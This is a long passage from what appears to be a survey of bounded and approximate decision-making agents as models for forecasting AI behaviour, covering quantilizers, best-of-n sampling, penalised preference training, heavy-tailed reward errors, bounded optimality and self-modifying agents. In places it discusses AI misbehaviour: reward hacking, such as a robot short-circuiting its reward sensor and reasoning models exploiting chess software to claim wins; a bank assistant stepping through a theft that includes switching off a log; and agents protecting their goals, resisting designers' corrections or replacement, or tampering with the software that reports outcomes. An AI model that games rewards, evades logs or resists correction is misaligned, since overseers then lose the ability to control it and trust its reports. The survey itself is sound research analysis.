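The guarantee weakens the case for instrumental convergence. In the earlier example, a maximiser that guards a house seizes the fire brigade for a tiny gain in safety. If one human guard in a million would seize it, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 does so with probability at most 1 in 50,000, however high the utility of the result.

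### Where the guarantee runs out

Even when a risk is small, multiplying it by 20 may do more harm than the better actions are worth. If a disaster costs $10 million, a base risk of 1 in 10,000 has an expected cost of $1,000, and the quantilizer's expected cost could be as high as $20,000. Its designer can be sure of a net gain only if the top 5% of actions are worth, on average, at least $19,000 more than a typical action. When all actions are about equally useful, imitating the human is better.

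The bound also covers only harm. An online essay, *when to use quantilization*, points out that quantilization is most useful when the effects missing from the utility function can only be bad. Suppose that half of a human's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden harm of 1,000. On average the human does no net harm. But the top 5% of actions by the agent's utility function might all come from the harmful half, in which case the quantilizer does 1,000 of net harm on average. The bound still holds, since the quantilizer's expected harm is only twice the human's 500, but the benefits that made the human's behaviour acceptable are gone. When hidden effects can be large in both directions, only exact imitation rules this out.

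Quantilizing repeatedly is more dangerous, because the increases in probability multiply. For example, an assistant at a bank might quantilize each decision separately with q = 0.05. A theft takes three steps: widening its own access, switching off a log and moving money. Bank staff take each step on 5% of occasions for innocent reasons, so if the steps are independent, all three happen together by chance once in 8,000 times. If each step is in the top 5% by expected utility when the assistant reaches it, the assistant takes all three every time. Each step becomes 20 times likelier, the most that q = 0.05 allows, which makes the whole theft 20³ = 8,000 times likelier. Quantilizing whole plans instead of single steps would limit the increase for any plan to 20 times, but it requires a trusted distribution over whole plans, which is harder to obtain.

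Someone also has to supply the base distribution and estimate its risk. A very accurate model of one person might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving the agent nothing to choose between. Designers may also be tempted to keep lowering q, because doing so seems to improve performance until, perhaps suddenly, something fails.

MIRI argued that quantilizers might avoid Armstrong's objection to satisficers, because handing a task to a maximiser would be bizarre for a human. This seems right for an agent that imitates shoppers, but it is less convincing for one that imitates software engineers, who routinely build systems to maximise scores. *Embedded Agency* observes that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. The bound still applies to the decision to build a successor, including any harm the successor does, but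 this is not very reassuring if the engineers it imitates are already taking a large risk.

The strongest practical objection to quantilizers is the loss of performance. With q = 0.05, the agent does about as well as the best one in twenty human attempts. If humans succeed at a task once in a million attempts, an agent needs a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably. A base risk of 1 in 10,000 is then multiplied by a million, which gives a bound above 1 and so doesn't limit the risk at all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that safer designs in general can reduce performance, and recommends measuring the trade-off under conditions as close as possible to real use. A developer in a competitive market would need a strong reason to accept a large loss of performance, so a quantilizer is a poor default assumption for forecasts.

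### An early test with corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) is an early study of how a quantilizer might cope with a faulty reward. It models an agent whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states. One example is a household robot that learns that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

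Their quantilizer explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a share ε of states is corrupt, and high rewards are common enough that at least a share 1 − δ of states passes the threshold. At most ε/(1 − δ) of the passing states are then corrupt. Setting δ = 1 − √ε makes this bound √ε, so the average true reward is at least (1 − √ε)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent's average true reward is at most about 0.06 below that of an agent that knows the true rewards.

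They tested this in a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and each goal square was worth 0.9. The number of goal squares was one, two or four, depending on the test. With four goal squares, a standard learning algorithm spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square and earned an average true reward of 0.009, while the quantilizer earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With one goal square, the quantilizer earned 0.05 to 0.38, less than the 0.45 it would have earned by choosing evenly between the goal and the corrupt square. Results varied a lot between runs because an agent that settles on the wrong square stays there.

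The benefit depends on whether the agent samples actions or states. Suppose one high-scoring action leads to a good state and ninety-nine others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that chooses among the actions with equal probability nearly always ends in the corrupt state, whereas one that chooses between the two states with equal probability ends there half the time. Everitt and colleagues designed a more general agent for this problem, but it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy, and they considered it unsuitable for practical use.

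### Picking the best of n samples

Language models make it easy to build a rough quantilizer using best-of-n sampling. A base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no reinforcement learning, provides a distribution over answers. A program draws n answers from the model, scores each with a reward model (a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer), and returns the one with the highest score.

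The quantilizer's bound also holds for this method, with n in place of 1/q. The program can return only an answer it has drawn. The chance of drawing a particular answer at least once in n attempts is at most n times its base probability p(a), because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The chance of returning that answer is therefore also at most n × p(a). Summing over answers, as before, shows that expected harm is at most n times the base model's. For n = 20 and a base risk of 1 in 10,000, the limit is again 1 in 500.

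A quantilizer with q = 0.05 never returns anything from the lower 95% of the distribution, but the best of 20 samples comes from there with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With either method, the risk compounds over repeated choices, so an agent that picks the best of 20 options at each of three steps can also make a harmful plan 8,000 times more likely.

The post *explained simply quantilizers* and its discussion suggest that making a quantilizer from a language model should not be hard now, but that it would probably perform too poorly to be practical. Drawing many samples takes a lot of compute, and there is no obvious way to train a model to give the selected answers directly. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem.

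### Training with a penalty for leaving the base model

The standard way of training language models on human preferences also starts from a base model and limits how far the trained model may move from it. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, looks for the policy P that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(P, p)

Here p is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from p. It is the average of ln(P(a)/p(a)) over the answers that P gives, and it is zero only when the two are identical. If r(a) is the reward for answer a, the best policy is

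P(a) = p(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this policy P\* and solve its formula for the reward, which gives r(a) = β ln(P\*(a)/p(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β × KL(P, P\*). The first term does not depend on P, and the second is highest, at zero, when P = P\*. (With equal base probabilities, this is the Boltzmann model of human choice with 1/β in place of its β, and some theorists read the same formula as describing an agent that pays for its thinking.)

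Suppose a base model gives an ordinary answer with probability 90%, a good one with probability 9.99%, and a flawed one with probability 0.01%. The reward model assigns them rewards of 1, 2 and 10 respectively, mistakenly scoring the flawed answer highest.

| Answer | Reward | Base model | Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | Best of 20 | Penalty, β = 2 | Penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 90% | 0% | 12.2% | 83.8% | 45.4% |
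| Good | 2 | 9.99% | 99.8% | 87.6% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| Flawed | 10 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 40.9% |

With β = 1, the flawed answer becomes about 4,000 times more likely than in the base model. The quantilizer also ranks it first, but uses only the ranking, so a reward of 10 million would have the same effect as a reward of 10. Under the penalty, an answer's probability relative to the others grows exponentially with its reward. At β = 1, every three extra points multiply that relative probability by about 20. The penalised policy therefore has no limit on harm that holds for all possible rewards.

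Limiting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 would restore a guarantee, because no answer could then become more than exp(1/β) times as likely, which is about 20 times when β = 1/3. But this can distort the goal. For example, a trading agent has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one if both earn the minimum reward.

A quantilizer with a given q makes no behaviour more than 1/q times as frequent as it is in the base distribution, so we could test whether a trained model resembles one by comparing it with its base model. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reports that reasoning models told to beat a strong chess engine often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. This looks more like the search for unusual high-scoring options that worried Taylor than like ordinary play, but without knowing how often the base models cheated, we cannot tell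 how much training increased the cheating.

### Errors with heavy tails

How much a penalty helps depends on how often the reward is badly wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward as the sum of an answer's true utility and an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but not exponentially rare, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model, with true utility no better than the base model's.

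Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. Errors above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this to 1 in 100,000, and otherwise matches the base model, increases its average reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence is only about 0.0003, because the policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time. Getting the same gain from larger, rarer errors makes the divergence smaller still.

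If the errors have light tails and are independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues proved similar results for an agent that accepts any option whose reward is above a rising threshold, which is close to a quantilizer with a shrinking q. With heavy-tailed errors, the average true utility of the accepted options falls back to the base average, because a very high reward is more likely to come from a large error than from high true utility. A quantilizer with a small enough q can therefore lose all the true utility it gained by selecting.

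The evidence from real reward models was mildly reassuring. A medium-sized open model scored 16,000 answers from a chat model, and the rewards roughly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails. An automated search for token sequences with very high rewards found none extreme enough to exploit. Using the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the models were small by today's standards.

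Light tails are also not enough if the errors depend on quality. Suppose only mediocre answers have errors, and these errors vary more than true quality does. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers. Kwa and colleagues think some such dependence explains why true performance began to fall in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2023 experiments when training optimised too hard against a reward model. They conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

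Later work extended the analysis to cases where optimisation does harm. Maier and colleagues summarise results from El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) on the gap between a proxy and the true goal. When the goal has a heavier tail than the gap, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the gap's tail becomes heavier, further optimisation becomes useless and then makes things worse, in some cases without limit.

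Maier and colleagues use this to argue for limiting the optimisation of general-purpose AI, which developers could do by stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity. Nobody can write the true goal down as a function, so we can't measure the tail of the gap or say in advance where optimisation will become harmful. They regard the harmful case as a plausible default, because a proxy for complex human preferences leaves many things out and the gap can grow along any of them.

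The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Ignorance of the tails is a good reason for caution, but it is not evidence that they are heavy, and the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Developers can also have people judge a model's answers during training and stop when quality falls, although this fails if the answers also fool the judges. If developers instead set a limit in advance, they cannot know whether it comes before the breaking point unless they can locate that point. A quantilizer's limit avoids this problem because it depends only on the risk of the base distribution. But that risk takes work to establish. To be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, one would need to observe about 30,000 independent actions without a disaster.

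## Agents limited by computation

Satisficers and quantilizers pass over better options because of their rule of choice, but an agent can also miss the best option because it lacks the time to find it. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone offers you £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You only have to say "181 and 457". The answer follows from arithmetic you already accept, so an ideal agent would be certain of it, but you probably can't do the calculation in time. Chess is a more extreme case. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force a draw. Two ideal agents who cared only about winning would know which of these is true, so before the first move they would agree a draw or one would resign.

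Several researchers have designed resource-limited reference agents to address this problem. If AI systems resemble such agents, we should be able to predict how their behaviour will change as computing becomes cheaper.

### The best program for a given machine

Working out how much to calculate before acting also takes calculation, and is often harder than the original problem. This makes it difficult to fix the ideal agent by having it account for the computation each decision takes and pick the best combination of calculation and action. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), proposed comparing whole programs instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better in the same environment.

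Let M be the machine, L(M) the finite set of programs it can run, and E a set of possible environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs the program l in E. The bounded-optimal program is then

l\* = the program l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E)

In other words, the chosen program is the one with the best expected result, delays included, among all programs that fit on the machine M when each is run in the environment. An ideal agent would instead maximise over every possible way of responding to observations, including ways that no program on M could compute in time.

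A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves, but under tournament rules it would run out of time and lose every game. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Only a tiny share of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected score against a given group of grandmasters, though Russell and Subramanian admitted that they could not say which.

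The utility function in this definition is the designer's, and the program need not contain it or do anything we would call planning. On a small machine, the best program might be little more than a list of reflexes.

Suppose a program can solve a problem by exact search, which is worth 10 and takes 5 seconds, or by a rule of thumb, which is worth 7 and takes 1 second. Each second reduces the value by 1. Russell and Subramanian proved that, when time reduces value at a fixed rate, the best program of this simple kind runs only the method with the highest value after that reduction. Exact search gives 10 − 5 = 5 and the rule of thumb gives 7 − 1 = 6, so the best program uses the rule of thumb.

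On a machine twice as fast, exact search gives 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and the rule of thumb gives 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, so the best program now uses exact search. On a machine s times as fast, the two methods give 10 − 5/s and 7 − 1/s. These are equal at s = 4/3, so exact search is better once the machine is more than a third faster. Someone who had watched only the slow machine might have taken the agent for a satisficer that was content with 7, but a satisficer that tried the rule of thumb first would keep using it at any speed. The model also predicts that if exact search were worth only 7, the agent would keep using the rule of thumb however fast the machine became.

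When the deadline is uncertain, the best program may combine methods. Suppose there is no penalty for taking longer, but a deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds. On the slow machine, exact search finishes in time half the time, for an average value of 5. The rule of thumb finishes in time 90% of the time, for an average of 6.3. A program that runs the rule of thumb and then an exact search has an answer worth 7 after one second and one worth 10 after six, so its average is 0.5 × 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.5. Russell and Subramanian applied this idea to a machine that sorts mail by reading handwritten addresses and must process each letter before the next arrives. The best programs ran a series of neural networks, starting with the quicker and less accurate ones.

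They also built a program that does well without knowing what kind of deadline it faces. It runs the best program for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two units, four, eight and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it always has an answer at least as good as that of a program designed for the actual deadline. Russell and Subramanian speculated that good designs should therefore remain good after fairly large changes in speed, unless the machine is so small that every change matters or so powerful that it can compute the ideal action. If so, forecasters could study today's designs and expect them to last. But the example above shows that an agent's choices may still change after a modest increase in speed.

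Limits on memory can also change how agents treat each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. If ideal players know the number of rounds, they defect in every one, because cooperation gains nothing in the last round, so it gains nothing in the round before, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are simple machines whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. A machine with too few states to count the rounds, for example, cannot save its defection for the last one. The ideal-agent model does not predict this cooperation. The result is uncomfortable because a better memory might make the players less cooperative.

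### Putting a price on thought

Russell and Subramanian offered bounded optimality as a goal for AI designers, and cognitive scientists use the same idea to describe people. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) treat human thinking as the optimal use of limited computational resources. The researcher states what problem the mind has to solve, which operations it can perform and how much of those resources each one uses. The researcher then derives the best procedure and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

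Suppose a person has to guess a quantity and starts from a number she happens to have heard. Her best possible estimate is 20, and each step of further thought halves the distance between her guess and 20. She loses 1 point for each unit of error and 3 points for each step. If she starts from 100, four steps take her to 60, 40, 30 and 25. A fifth step would reduce her error by only 2.5, which is worth less than the 3 points she would lose by taking it, so she stops at 25. If she starts from 0, she stops at 15. Her guess is biased towards the starting number, which psychologists call anchoring, even though she has made the best use of her effort. The model also predicts that if she lost 2 points for each unit of error, she would take another step and halve the bias.

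Lieder and Griffiths claim that models of agents with limited computation can reconcile the mind's most impressive abilities with people's apparent irrationality. An essay published by Edge makes the same case for both people and machines. Deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car isn't much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds, so a standard of rationality that ignores time is wrong for both.

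Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, measure the resources used in thinking in units of information. Their agent starts with a default distribution over its options and maximises expected utility minus a penalty for changing that distribution. The same formula is used in training language models to penalise departures from the base model. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) explains the physical reasoning. Every decision-maker is a physical system and processes information through physical processes, so thermodynamics can be used to measure the resources this takes.

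In the umbrella example with an 80% chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 7 and leaving it has 2. Suppose the agent's default is to choose each half the time, and each bit of information it uses reduces its utility by 1.39. (This corresponds to β = 0.5 in the Boltzmann model.) Without any thought, the agent gets 4.5 on average. Always taking the umbrella uses one bit, which leaves 7 − 1.39 = 5.61. The agent does best by taking it only 92% of the time, which gives an expected utility of 6.62 and uses 0.61 bits, leaving 6.62 − 0.85 = 5.77.

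If the penalty for processing information were a tenth as large, the agent would practically always take the umbrella. With the original penalty but a difference of only 0.5 between the two options, it would choose the better one just 56% of the time. The model therefore predicts that errors will be most common where they matter least, and that they will disappear as the penalty approaches zero, where Ortega and Braun recover the ideal maximiser.

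The information-cost model penalises an agent for each bit of information it needs to reach an answer, not for each second it spends computing. Zermelo's question about chess has only three possible answers, so moving from total ignorance to the right one takes less than two bits, but it would take far more calculation than any computer can do. The model fits a person who picks hastily among options that she could easily compare. It fits much less well when the answer is short but the calculation is long, such as finding the prime factors of a large number.

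Developers already train many language models with a penalty of the same form, so a good fit between the formula and their behaviour would not tell us much. The formula describes the policy that the training aims for, and a language model could match it without economising on computation. A better test would be to let the same language model reason for longer before it answers, and see whether its serious errors disappear before its minor ones.

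### Learning which advice to trust

The agents above require someone to know how much each way of thinking is worth. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops this requirement. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions and learns from the results which methods to trust.

One of their examples is a choice between a certain 0.6 and a bet that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent can only calculate the digit and bet if it is a 1, but nobody is likely to manage that calculation. Taking the 0.6 seems obviously right, because the digit might as well be a coin toss to anyone who can't calculate it. But the standard theory doesn't allow the agent to treat it as one, because an ideal agent knows every mathematical truth and so assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to the digit being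 1.

Knowing everything also leads to contradictions when an agent's options depend on what it will choose. Suppose an agent can take a certain payoff of 1/2 or a box that contains 1 if the agent's own program chooses the 1/2, and nothing if it chooses the box. Whichever option the agent knows it will take, it would prefer the other, so no agent that knows its own choice in advance can choose optimally. Ordinary strategic situations have some of the same difficulty, because each player is trying to predict the others.

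In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, the agent chooses an option at each step and estimates its reward, between 0 and 1. It also consults a set of hypotheses, which are procedures it has enough computing power to run. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts the reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two requirements.

The first is that it must not go on overestimating. Over T rounds, the average of

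estimate − reward

must not stay above zero as T grows. The other requirement concerns hypotheses that keep promising more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may ignore such a hypothesis only if it has a reason. It has to keep testing the hypothesis by doing what it recommends, and the running total of

reward − promise

over those tests must fall without limit.

Neither requirement achieves much alone. For example, an agent could avoid overestimating by choosing badly and expecting little. To see how they work together, suppose that each round offers a choice between a bet on a new, very remote digit of π and a guaranteed payment x, which varies from round to round. Consider the hypothesis that the agent should take the payment and will receive exactly x. This hypothesis is always correct about the reward, so the agent can reject it only a limited number of times, and from some round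 onwards the agent's estimate must be at least x.

Another hypothesis recommends betting and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis earn 0.5 on average. This is more than the hypothesis promised, so the agent must eventually stop rejecting it. The same is true for any promise below 1/2. The agent's estimate must therefore approach or exceed the larger of 1/2 and x. Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn that much on average. To do so, it must bet in nearly every round where x is below 1/2 and take the payment in nearly every round where x is above 1/2.

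If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent's average reward approaches (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55. Always taking the payment would earn 0.45 and always betting would earn 0.5. An agent that could calculate the digits would bet only on the 1s and earn 0.725. A hypothesis that predicted a reward of 0.9 from every bet would fall short by an average of 0.4 per test, so after 100 tests its total would be around −40. The agent could safely ignore it most of the time, but would still have to test it occasionally.

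Such an agent can run on a real computer. Oesterheld and colleagues build one as an auction, in which each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that overestimate the reward run out of wealth, but a small allowance lets them bid again later. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it consults.

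The guarantees are quite general. If one option always gives a reward of at least a certain amount, and the agent can identify that option and the amount with little computation, the agent's average reward will in the limit be at least that high. A series of trades that the agent could decline therefore can't keep taking money from it at a steady rate. The agent also learns to value an unpredictable option at its average reward, even if the rewards come from a fixed calculation that the agent can't perform.

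However, these guarantees hold only in the limit, so the agent could still lose its first million bets on π. Oesterheld and colleagues say that we could not use any theory in practice to decide what odds to accept on an unproved conjecture. Their agent also cares only about the current round in an endless series. It is therefore a poor model for the decisions that matter most for AI risk, which may come only once or be impossible to reverse. An agent that must keep testing hypotheses that predict high rewards could do serious damage with a single test.

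The theory also leaves open whether two such agents will cooperate. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where some standard learning methods end in mutual defection, these agents can learn to cooperate. But they can also come arbitrarily close to any other mixture of outcomes that gives each player more than it could secure by itself.

Oesterheld and colleagues drew on an earlier idea called logical induction, which assigns changing probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Levine describes it as a market in which each statement has a price, set so that no trader with limited computing time and limited risk can make unlimited profits. An agent could use these prices to judge how likely another program is to cooperate before the agent has a proof either way.

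*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, identifies two things that forecasting needs and logical induction doesn't provide: an upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing can do, and a practical estimate of how much computing it needs for a given task. Bounded inductive rationality doesn't provide them either. A theory that did would make some machine learning experiments unnecessary, because researchers would already know the results.

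### What computational limits predict

Every bounded-optimal agent is still a maximiser of a sort, since its program has the highest expected utility of all those the machine can run, so instrumental convergence can still apply to it. The best program for the guardian of the house won't try to seize the fire brigade if the computation needed to work out how outweighs the benefit of an extra 0.001 probability of success. Once computation is plentiful enough, it will try. Computational limits may therefore postpone the behaviour that worries safety researchers without removing the reason for it.

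Limits on computation also give an agent a reason to seek more hardware. AIXI has no such reason, because it already has unlimited computing and would gain nothing by thinking faster. In the example of exact search and the rule of thumb, doubling the speed raises the best result from 6 to 7.5, so a faster machine is worth up to 1.5 per problem to an agent that could get one. The familiar prediction that advanced AI will seek computing power therefore depends on the AI being resource-limited.

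It is less clear that real AI systems are bounded-optimal, because training would have to find the best program for the machine, or one close to it. Russell and Subramanian proved for their simple agents that if each learned method is within ε of the best method with the same running time, and the estimates of the methods' values are within δ of the truth, then with high probability the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2δ. This is reassuring for short sequences of methods, but it doesn't cover a single large neural network that has to learn everything at once.

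The penalties for computation in these models are also free parameters. Suppose an agent uses the rule of thumb on the slow machine, but we don't know the penalty per second, c. We can infer only that 7 − c is greater than 10 − 5c, so c is above 0.75. On a machine twice as fast, the agent will switch to exact search only if c is below 1.5, so we can't predict whether it will switch, even though we have assumed that it is bounded-optimal. If it had instead used a crude method worth 4 that takes half a second on the slow machine, we could have explained that too, by assuming that c is above 6.

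With enough freedom of this kind, a model can fit any error, which makes it as uninformative as the utility function of Shah's twitching robot. Lieder and Griffiths start from the similar problem that infinitely many mechanisms can generate any given observation. Assuming that the mind uses its resources well rules out most of them, but only if something other than the behaviour being explained determines what those resources are.

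It is easier to test whether limited computation causes an agent's mistakes when the agent is a machine. A researcher can give a program twice as much time and change nothing else, whereas nobody can double the speed of a person's brain. If the program then makes the same mistakes at the same rate, a shortage of time was probably not the cause. Chess engines generally play better when they have longer to search, which suggests that limited time does cause some of their mistakes.

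A system's reliance on habits is not evidence against the ideal-agent model, because maximising expected utility is a standard for choices and doesn't require anyone to calculate. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that if calculating takes time or effort, turning left or turning right generally has a higher expected utility than working out which is better. A habit that usually leads to the best action is therefore a way of maximising that takes little time or effort. The ideal and limited models differ only where the limited agent can't find the best action with a reasonable amount of time and effort, so those are the cases to look at.

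### Predicting approximate maximisers from their behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how well an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new environment from its behaviour in a familiar one. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of cause and effect, and that in the familiar environment it is right about what its decisions lead to. The observer knows the agent's goal and has seen the results of every decision in that environment, but can't see the internal model.

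One example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Two in five patients have high blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of these patients and treatment B for half of them. Over the whole population, A works for 60% and B for 40%, so the AI prescribes A. Doctors now plan to use the AI for people who take a second drug, which gives all of them high blood pressure.

The observations show how the treatments work for the 40% who had that blood pressure anyway. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond to either treatment with their blood pressure changed. Treatment A might therefore work for anything from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and treatment B for 20% to 80%, so the advantage of A over B lies between −40 and +80 percentage points. The AI's choice will depend on its internal model, but its past behaviour fits some models that favour A and others that favour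 B. We therefore can't tell which treatment it will prescribe, even though it is an exact maximiser with a known goal.

With more favourable data, a maximiser would certainly prescribe treatment A. Suppose 90% of patients already had the relevant blood pressure, and that the patients in this group for whom A worked made up 70% of the whole population, while those for whom treatment B worked made up 50%. Results for the other 10% are unknown, so A would work for 70% to 80% of the new patients and B for 50% to 60%. A's advantage would therefore be at least 10 percentage points on any internal model.

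An approximate maximiser might still prescribe the worse treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe such an agent as one that reliably rejects an option only if another is better by more than some margin λ. The observer can then rule out treatment B only if the advantage of A is certain to exceed λ. The prediction in the last example holds if λ is 5 points, but if λ is 15 points, the agent might prescribe either treatment. The observer therefore also has to know λ or estimate it from behaviour.

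Relaxing the other assumptions also widens the range. If the AI's beliefs about its familiar environment may be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the advantage of A in the original example lies between −55 and +88 points. If the AI pursues a substitute for the intended goal, and the substitute is met in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment works, the advantage lies between −64 and +82 points. If we know only that something about blood pressure has changed, past behaviour is uninformative.

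These are worst cases. A doctor who knew how the drugs work could rule out many of the possible internal models, and so could an observer who had watched the AI in several environments. Bellot and colleagues show that both kinds of information narrow the range. Still, their results imply that the behaviour of advanced AI is hard to forecast from tests in familiar settings. This is true even for exact maximisers, and forecasting gets harder when maximisation is only approximate.

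### Living agents as the model

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, proposes that researchers should think of general AI as they think of animals, including humans, which are the only general intelligence we know. By analogy with bounded rationality, he defines bounded alignment as behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily optimal. He thinks we should expect no more of AI than we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals.

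Minai argues that an agent can't be both very useful and completely safe. A very useful agent needs abilities such as autonomy, creativity, its own motivation and lifelong learning to cope with an unpredictable world. The same abilities would let it deceive and disobey, and later learning could erase any good behaviour it was built with. He claims that even a robot waiter would need all of these abilities. That seems too strong, because a restaurant could get a lot of use from a robot with no goals of its own.

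In this model, an agent's behaviour comes from a hierarchy of drives. Self-preservation is the most basic, and others, such as avoiding risk and seeking dominance, build on it. We would also expect an ideal agent to preserve itself, but only as a means to its goal. We could tell the two apart by offering to replace a system with a successor that would do its job better. A maximiser that cared only about the job would agree, while an agent with an animal's drive to survive would resist.

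The main weakness of the proposal is that Minai himself expects general AI to be very unlike an animal. It would not be biological, have family ties like an animal's, or age and die on the same timescale, and it could easily copy its mind and quickly modify it. These differences affect the drives that the model relies on. Animals fear death because those that didn't left fewer descendants, but a program that its owners can restore from a backup has no such history. A language model may have picked up some of these attitudes from human writing, but that would be a reason to study its training rather than compare it with an animal.

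Minai proposes that developers make AI more like living agents so that people can understand it. They would give it similar drives and a similar way of processing information, and teach it ethics in stages from the beginning, as parents teach children. This turns a descriptive model into a design proposal, which is useful for forecasting only if developers adopt it. It might also make AI more dangerous in one respect, because living agents have a drive to survive, which most safety researchers would be very reluctant to build in.

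## Self-modifying agents with small errors of choice or of knowledge

The agents described so far keep the same rule of choice, but a capable AI system could perhaps rewrite its own program. Omohundro argued in 2008 that such a system would protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. Goal preservation is therefore one of the means that instrumental convergence predicts. It matters for risk because a system that protects its goals would also protect mistaken ones.

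### A perfect maximiser that can rewrite itself

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. In its model, every action specifies both what the agent does in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. Each step gives a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts future utility by a factor of γ per step, where γ is less than 1.

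How an agent uses its ability to modify itself depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose a chess program discovers a bug in its interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

- If it scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, it makes the change. In the worst case, it then cares only about staying switched on.
- If it uses its current utility function but ignores the effect of the change on its later moves, it is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident.
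- If it uses its current utility function and foresees how its later self would play, it refuses, because its later self would have no reason to win.

The theorem applies to agents that refuse for this reason. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. If it considers a policy that would act worse after some possible observation, it rejects that policy, because it gives every observation a positive probability and so the new policy has a strictly lower expected utility than the current one. The agent may still rewrite itself to run faster. Hibbard's earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues showed that the agent remains safe however it chooses between equally good policies.

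They also assume that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on its modifications. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), common learning methods don't meet the theorem's conditions. Some agents learn which actions lead to reward without predicting what will happen, so they never use their current utility function to evaluate possible futures. Others don't predict how a modification will change their policy, and a learned reward function may favour modification. Even when the conditions hold, the chess program might still tamper with the software that reports who won, because that changes what it observes rather than its utility function.

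Stable goals also don't guarantee safety. Everitt and colleagues note that their agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly specified utility function. If it is supposed to learn its goals over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning them.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not neglecting the means to a goal it has. But the agent in the theorem decides whether to rewrite itself while it still has the old goal, and takes into account the effect on that goal. The objection is about what we should call rational, and does not affect the theorem.

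### Slightly bad choices

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when the agent is only nearly perfect. One of their agents has the right goals and beliefs but may choose an option whose expected discounted utility is up to ε below the best. They measure its loss at step t as the difference between what it could still achieve from then on and what it will achieve, counted from step t. On average over what the agent might observe,

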